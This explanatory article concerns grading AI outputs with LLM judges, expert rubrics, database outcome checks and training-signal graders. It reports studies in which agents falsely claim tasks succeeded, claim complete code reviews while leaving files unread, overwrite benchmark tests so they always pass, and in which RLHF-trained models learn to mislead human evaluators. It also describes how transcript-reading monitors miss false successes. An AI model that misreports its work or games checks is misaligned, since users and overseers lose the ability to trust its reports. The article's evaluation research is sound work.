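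A correct reference can omit true details, but here the judge could have looked for them in the article. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation.

Two more runs with the same judge and dataset gave nearly the same result. A small language model decided whether each complaint referred to the labelled error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A second model accepted fewer matches, but the drop was about the same whether or not the judge had seen the article, so lenient matching probably doesn't explain why the article helped.

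### When a reference helps

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reference answers made LLM judges more accurate on open-ended tasks. The study tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. The judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a plain prompt, 74.0% with the best existing prompt that used no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it.

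Instructions on how to use the reference mattered, since two earlier prompts that included it with little explanation reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The new prompt added instructions to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5%, but better instructions without a reference had already brought it to 72.3%. Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 85.2% to 85.9%.

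One of the five datasets consists of summaries, and the reference helped there too, so the type of text doesn't explain the difference from the news experiment. The judges had different tasks. Kumar and colleagues' judge had to decide whether each sentence was wrong, so any true detail missing from the reference could produce a false complaint. Shi and colleagues' judges only had to choose between two answers, and a penalty for extra detail changes that choice only if it affects one answer much more than the other.

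The labels also measured different things. In the news experiment, people had marked factual errors. Shi and colleagues used people's preferences, which depend largely on how well an answer follows the instruction. Resemblance to a good answer is fair evidence that an answer does so, and judges that picked the answer more similar to the reference agreed with people 77.7% of the time. Unlike in the news experiment, the reference also didn't compete with a source document in the judge's prompt. A pipeline that needs both kinds of grade could therefore use two calls, one that checks facts against the source and one that compares overall quality with a reference.

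Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40, and two small models learned to imitate them. Each small model then wrote five new answers per instruction, judged them in pairs itself, and trained on the best and worst. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with a GPT-4 model as the baseline. ArmoRM is a separately trained reward model that replaced the small model's own judgements.

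| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own judgements, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own judgements with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM's judgements | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Adding the reference to self-judging raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points and brought both models to about ArmoRM's level. The smallest gain is within the margin of error. Both benchmarks measure what an LLM judge prefers, so these scores don't show that the models became more truthful. But the reference clearly helped both models in coding and mathematics, where a better score is more likely to reflect a correct answer.

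### Write criteria that a judge can mark

Checking an answer's sources or its individual claims will not show that it left out something important. When Agnoli and colleagues marked the AI Overviews against the physicians' criteria, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost.

Those criteria came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published by OpenAI in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and carries between −10 and 10 points. A judge marks every criterion as met or not met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the formula:

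score = total points of the criteria that the answer meets / total of all the positive points

The rubric below is for grading an answer to a question about a missed dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The answer is clear and polite but recommends taking a double dose the next day. The last rubric item is from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Item | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take a missed dose only if it is still the same day | +7 | No |
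| Says to tell the clinic about the missed dose | +5 | Yes |
| Explains the advice in plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin after missing a dose | −8 | Yes |

The answer scores (5 + 3 − 8)/(7 + 5 + 3) = 0. If the last item were replaced with a vaguer one, "The advice is medically accurate", worth +8, a judge that doesn't know the rule about double doses might mark it as met because the answer sounds sensible. The score would then be (5 + 3 + 8)/(7 + 5 + 3 + 8) = 0.70.

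For the specific item, the judge only has to find a recommendation in the text, because the physician has already decided that the recommendation is dangerous. The judge needs its own medical knowledge to grade the vague item, as it would with no rubric.

Where the rubric had a general item asking for no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of overviews passed it. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. Among overviews that had passed the general item, 28% made such a claim. GPT-4.1 graded both kinds of item, so the specific wording evidently helped it find errors it had otherwise missed.

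### How well the judge agrees with physicians

HealthBench compared GPT-4.1's marks with those of physicians using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "met" and another for "not met", then averages the two. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

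This makes the judge about as reliable as a single physician on those items, which is a modest standard because physicians often disagree about open-ended cases. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a study of emergency cases in which physicians gave the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time.

The check also covered only part of the benchmark. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 60,896 physician labels all concern 34 consensus criteria, which HealthBench uses across many conversations. The check therefore doesn't directly measure how well the judge marks the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular questions. The overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria for accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the question-specific ones, so a judge's errors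 could differ considerably between the two groups. Developers who write new items should have experts mark a sample of answers against them.

HealthBench Professional, a successor, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, each with its own physician-written rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores adjusted for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet the positive items, and the longer overviews scored slightly higher in Agnoli and colleagues' study. Like style control, the adjustment may also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete.

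In HealthBench, points for one item can make up for failing another, so an answer can lose eight points for dangerous advice and earn them back with good explanations. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, requires an answer to reach all of its thresholds. A developer can do something similar by failing any answer that meets an item describing serious harm, whatever its total score.

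### The Polish appeal-board exam

A rubric from experts can still be too vague for an automated judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three AI systems the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate has two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee marked the three judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

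The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same texts. They gave it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| System | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), examiners | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), examiners | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

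The examiners failed all three systems, while GPT-4o gave them all comfortable passes. For the two larger systems, GPT-4o and the examiners nearly agreed on language, so almost all of the difference came from the legal content. The examiners considered Bielik's judgment close to unintelligible, but GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best judgment.

The largest disagreement was over legal provisions. The texts cited provisions that didn't exist and applied real ones to the wrong issue. The examiners admitted the judgments had looked correct to them too, until they read them closely.

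The item on legal provisions was worth 30 points and covered whether the text used existing, necessary and applicable laws. An examiner knows the statute and can mark this, but GPT-4o had to work out which laws were necessary and check every citation, largely from memory. More specific items would have left it less to do. One could specify the provision that decides the case and how it applies. Another could deduct points for each provision that doesn't exist, which a program could check by looking up the citations in the statute. Control submissions, such as a judgment from another case, could also have revealed the problem before the researchers compared any scores.

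The study used only three texts and one judge from 2024, so it can't establish how often this happens. The examiners evidently knew that they were marking AI systems, which may have made them stricter, but strictness can't explain the citations to laws that don't exist. Newer judges may also be better at telling good answers from bad ones. The wide spread of marks in the German law benchmark suggests this, but it doesn't prove that the marks are right.

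### What rubric judges get wrong together

Adding more judges is unlikely to fix a weak rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language models repeated 96.0% of a decision model's most confident errors. Using more expensive models from the same companies only lowered this to 94.8%.

The language-model judges also agreed more with one another than with the human raters on items with several levels. For essays by learners of English, the raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving judges an example essay for each level, which might convey any unwritten conventions behind the raters' marks, but they haven't tested this.

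Rewording the rubric without consulting the human raters is unlikely to help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people. A developer who sees the judges agree more after such an edit could easily conclude that the rubric has improved.

Human labellers can also reward the wrong thing. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contains long answers to Reddit questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on who wrote each answer matched 68.1% of the human labels. The three language models read the answers and matched between 65.0% and 71.6%, and none did significantly better than the rule. The ChatGPT answers may have been better, but a judge could have done just as well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

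A simple baseline can reveal this before anyone trusts the judge's accuracy. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, giving every answer the same level matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the three language models did. A developer can calculate how well the experts' marks can be predicted from the most common mark, the answer's length or its author, and should be suspicious of a judge that does no better.

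## Grade an agent by what it changed, not by what it reported

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, meaning that the agent reports a task as done when the system's recorded state shows it is not.

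An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a booking system. Its work usually leaves a record in a database or file that a program can read directly, whereas a summary or a legal opinion is only text. Anthropic's engineering advice therefore distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and which tools it called, from the outcome, which is the state of the system at the end. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists.

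### False success in customer service

Advani analysed 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools. A program then compares the final state with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this test.

Advani sorted the failures by the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into a third group.

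| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of the failures. As a share of all runs, false success is about 10% in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom. Matching phrases is a crude way to label messages, but a person who read 200 of the failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

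In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may explain the low rate. An agent has less opportunity to claim that a failed repair worked if the customer can see that it didn't. But telecom is the only domain that works this way, and it had just 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could be responsible.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

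### Judges that read the transcript

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones. Each judge read a transcript, decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence. Advani converted each answer into a suspicion score and evaluated the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a pass mark or on how common false successes are.

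| Judge | Full transcript | Last message removed | Only requests and tool records | Full transcript and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Two other prompts, a checklist and an instruction to go through the transcript turn by turn, did no better, so no combination exceeded 0.65. The test used about 200 runs, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, and small differences between the prompts could be due to chance.

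Confident wording affected the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completeness than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. A monitoring system built on such a judge would mostly catch agents that admit their failures.

Yet removing the last message helped only slightly. Agents also tend to end confidently when they succeed, so a judge can't use the wording to tell real successes from false ones. Without the message, the judge still has to work out whether the tool calls produced the right result. Many errors elsewhere occur because judges lack the source material. These judges had more than that, since the task specification listed the expected actions, but they made little use of it. One possible reason is that some of the evidence was missing. Advani cut tool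 results to 300 characters when preparing transcripts for another part of the study, and the judges may have read the same shortened versions.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Examples in *GAUGE* (2026) suggest that newer ones catch some false successes and miss others. In one, a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck and polyester. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right and reported that it had made both modifications, but it had left one order unchanged. Two automated graders gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. In another, an agent rebooked a flight incorrectly and the simulated customer thanked it. One grader gave the conversation 7, and GPT-5.4 gave it 1.

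### Detectors that count words

As an alternative to LLM judges, Advani proposes a small program that uses less compute and learns which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. The most useful include "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". The program reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data and takes about a millisecond per transcript.

Like the judges, this detector reads surface signs and never queries the database, but it has learned to treat confident phrases as suspicious. The labels also make its task easier, because a run counts as a false success only if it contains a phrase claiming completion, while a real success need not contain one. Advani tested for this by removing the detector's 30 most useful features, which barely changed the result. Training it without the last message lowered its AUROC only from 0.934 to 0.924 on a random split of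 the runs. So the detector does not depend on a few phrases, but it still depends on the domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored below 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's score to 0.83.

If a team reviews the 10% of runs that the detector finds most suspicious, it will catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs will be false alarms. Advani contrasts this with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. Their share of all runs equals the published precision times the share of runs flagged, divided by the published recall, which gives about 7% in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of the runs can catch at most 22% of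 them, even with a perfect judge. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the detector still scores higher on it.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, provides less evidence than it seems to. Its agents use simulated apps for email, payments and music, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs in which agents of two designs recorded a status, 75.8% recorded success. This supports the finding that false success is common, although the models are old. The detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on these runs and the best judge 0.54, but both had to separate false successes from honest failures, which a program can do by reading the status field. Because every run had failed, a perfect judge would mark them all as failed and score 0.5.

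Advani presents the detector as a way to sort runs for human review and recommends checking the system's state directly where more is at stake. In a small test that supports this approach, GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures to sound confident. The detector's verdict changed in 10 cases, although the recorded actions and outcomes were the same.

### Reviews that skipped files

Some tasks change nothing that a program could query. An agent that reviews code, for example, may produce only a report. The developer can still compare the report with the log of what the agent did.

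In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 models and five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

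A program counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% its final report didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs.

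The next table gives the number of runs out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Read part of every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

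Grok 4.6 rarely claimed to have done a complete review, but it did not mention the gap in more than half of its runs. Counting only false statements would have made it seem the most honest of the six.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories. It received each report and the program's list of read and unread files, so it only had to compare the two. Advani's judges had the harder task of working out what had happened from a transcript.

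The researchers had planted defects in each collection, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

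In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of the review to subagents. More runs then covered every file, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete runs were still misleading.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. But the coverage count doesn't require a judge, and a developer can attach a similar list of unread files to every report an agent writes.

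### When agents check their own work

Even if a developer asks an agent to verify its work before reporting, the report can still be wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test program. Its work later failed the official tests on exactly those points.

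Self-checks can also be too shallow. According to *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several devices, agents often confirm only that a file exists or that a command returned without an error. They don't check whether the file's contents are right.

Robot tasks let researchers compare an agent's final claim with a physical result. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. A hidden program checked whether each attempt had succeeded, and the agent never saw the result. The table covers the failed attempts of the three strongest systems, each of which made 75 attempts. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

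| Model and harness | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

The attempts with no claim had all run out of time or tool calls. If we leave them out, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success in 48% of its failures with either harness, and GPT-6 Astra in 18%. A tight budget can therefore make an agent look more honest, because the agent may be cut off before it makes a false claim.

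*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates on 30 other simulated robot tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was nearly five times its rate in Lyu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks, budgets and controls, so a rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

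In many of these episodes, the agent already had the evidence it needed. Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images the agent had received to a judge in a fresh session. On 23 of the tasks, the judge recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent. The agents had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A separate judge with the final images may therefore help, but these figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a task that had succeeded.

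Checking each step did not stop the agent from claiming completion when it had failed. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after the robot grasped or placed an object. Without these checks, 16 of 60 episodes failed, and the agent claimed completion in 14 of them. When the system reported failed actions to the agent, it claimed completion in 13 of 16 failures. When the system also retried those actions, it did so in 15 of 20. The share of failures with a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but only because more episodes failed. Each grasp and placement can succeed even when the final arrangement is wrong.

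### Write the outcome check before the run

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel booking K7 and refund $686 to the original card. Before running any agent, the developer writes down the required end state as a condition that a program can test:

K7 is cancelled, and K7 has exactly one refund, and the amount is $686, and the refund went to the original card, and no other booking has changed

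*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls such a condition a postcondition. It warns against checking only that a record exists, because a partly successful action will pass that check. The next table applies a weak check and the full condition to some invented end states.

| State of the database after the run | Check that a refund exists | Full condition |
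|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Fail | Fail |
| K7 cancelled, refund of $68.60 | Pass | Fail |
| K7 cancelled, two refunds of $686 | Pass | Fail |
| K7 cancelled and refunded, another customer's booking also cancelled | Pass | Fail |
| K7 cancelled and refunded correctly, no other booking changed | Pass | Pass |

The grading program should query the database itself and ignore both the agent's message and the tool's reply, since a tool can return "OK" before the change takes effect. Because of this delay, the program can query too early and mark a completed task as failed, so it should repeat the query for a set time before grading the task.

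Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected rules like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

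For end states, the checklist requires a condition that accepts every correct result. If the airline may pay a refund in two parts, the condition above is too strict. The condition should also check things the agent should leave alone, like the other customer's booking. It should be complex enough that a random change won't satisfy it. The developer must restore the original state before each run and keep the agent away from the answers and the test files. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything.

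Two trial runs will reveal many of the remaining faults. The first uses an agent that does nothing, which should fail. On the airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, such an agent passed 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Those tasks included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the correct end state is an unchanged database. An outcome check for these tasks needs a second condition, such as requiring the agent to look up the fare rules and tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed. The developer should publish the do-nothing score alongside the other scores.

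The second trial uses a known good solution, which should pass. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the check is wrong. Repeating this trial later can show whether the check still works. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This understated one agent's performance on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

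A check can pass both trials and still be unsound. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its checks looked in the database log for a SLEEP command, which attackers use to make a database pause and so reveal information. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Both trials would have missed it, because doing nothing would have failed the check and a real attack would have passed. The developer therefore also needs a third kind of trial, with solutions that are wrong in plausible ways.

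### Software tests that pass bad code

For programming tasks, the outcome check is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves one by changing the code so that it passes the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether the projects would accept changes that pass.

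Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when graded by the maintainers than when graded by the tests.

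Reviewers rejected some changes only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer but not to someone who just needs a working program. Other changes passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and those are false positives by any standard. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers, as a human contributor usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

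Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a review by experienced engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and would fail a correct solution. Others covered too little of the requested feature and would pass an incomplete solution. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

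OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting an incomplete solution or by guessing a hidden requirement, and the score doesn't show which.

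### The right result by the wrong route

An agent can also reach the correct end state while breaking the rules, for example by refunding the right amount to the right card without first confirming the customer's identity. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that, depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the successes tau-bench recorded violated procedure, and that excluding them changed the ranking of the models. According to Advani, the study used LLM judges for some of its criteria, so these percentages include the judges' errors.

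A program can check some rules from the tool log, such as whether an identity check came before the refund. For other requirements, a judge can use tools to inspect the files or database directly. However, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues found in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) that such judges can still defer to misleading context.

Outcome checks make errors like any other grader, and a developer can measure those errors on a labelled sample of runs. Measuring them is especially important if the developer also plans to train the agent on the results. The people labelling the runs need to see the system's final state as well as the transcript, since the panel that read the T-shirt conversation gave it a good score too.

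## Use a grader as a training signal

A developer can also use a grader to choose which of a model's answers to keep, or to decide what the model learns next. The grader's mistakes then matter more, because the developer keeps any wrong answers the grader accepts, along with the right ones.

### Choosing among many answers

Suppose a system writes several answers to a question, one of them correct, and returns an answer that the grader passes, choosing at random if several pass. The grader is fairly good, passing 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of k wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.9^k.

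| Wrong answers beside the correct one | Some wrong answer passes | System returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 9 | 61% | 36% |
| 19 | 86% | 58% |
| 49 | 99% | 81% |

The grader still does better than picking an answer at random, which would return a wrong answer 98% of the time in the last row. But its 10% false-positive rate is a poor guide to how often the returned answer is wrong. If none of 20 answers is correct, at least one passes 88% of the time, so a system that keeps writing answers until one passes will usually return a wrong answer on the questions it can't solve. Real wrong answers often share a mistake and pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes grows more slowly as the system writes more answers.

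Training repeats the selection and changes what the model writes. Suppose a model never answers certain questions correctly, and the grader passes 5% of its plainly worded answers to them and 60% of its confident ones. If the model words 10% of these answers confidently at first, the false-positive rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. If it then learns to imitate the answers that passed, 57% of its next answers are confident and the false-positive rate rises to 36%. After a second round, 94% are confident and the rate is 57%. The grader hasn't changed, but the false-positive rate that the developer measured before training no longer applies.

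### The 2024 study of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch.

One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was to write Python programs. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

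They then paid 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs, with bonuses for correct decisions. Those checking answers had the passage and three minutes per answer, and those checking programs had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The false-positive rates cover questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

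| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved correctness. With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. After RLHF, incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and their code was harder to read. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

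Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model was given passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them, so it could not learn to answer correctly. After training, it gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

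They reran the version with the Arena reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the change of model or prompt may be part of the reason accuracy stopped falling.

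Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators' errors in the original study still measure how convincing those models became. But that study is better evidence about training against a grader that lacks the source than about RLHF in general. The critics also accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other material. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of answers after RLHF. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading with true statements).

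### Revising on a judge's report

A grader's errors can also spread without any training if a model rewrites its answers to satisfy a judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to IFEval's instructions, which contained 1,664 constraints on things like length, format and keywords. A judge reported what was wrong with each response, the model revised it, and IFEval's program counted the constraints met. The researchers ran similar tests on HaluEval's questions and GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

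| What the model received | IFEval constraints met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| True report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

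For IFEval and GSM8K, the missing material was the task itself, and for HaluEval it was the background knowledge. The true report listed the constraints the response had failed for IFEval. For GSM8K and HaluEval, it stated only that the answer was wrong.

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's reports lowered scores because the model broke constraints it had already met. With only an instruction to revise, the model fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With the reports, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these, and the model broke the other 146 while making other changes. Over successive rounds of revision on a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

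Deployed judges usually see the user's request, so hiding the whole task is an extreme test. Kumar and colleagues therefore also showed the judge the request without its constraints, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. The pattern was the same when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Claude's feedback made performance worse on all three tasks when it didn't have the material, but improved it on all three when it did.

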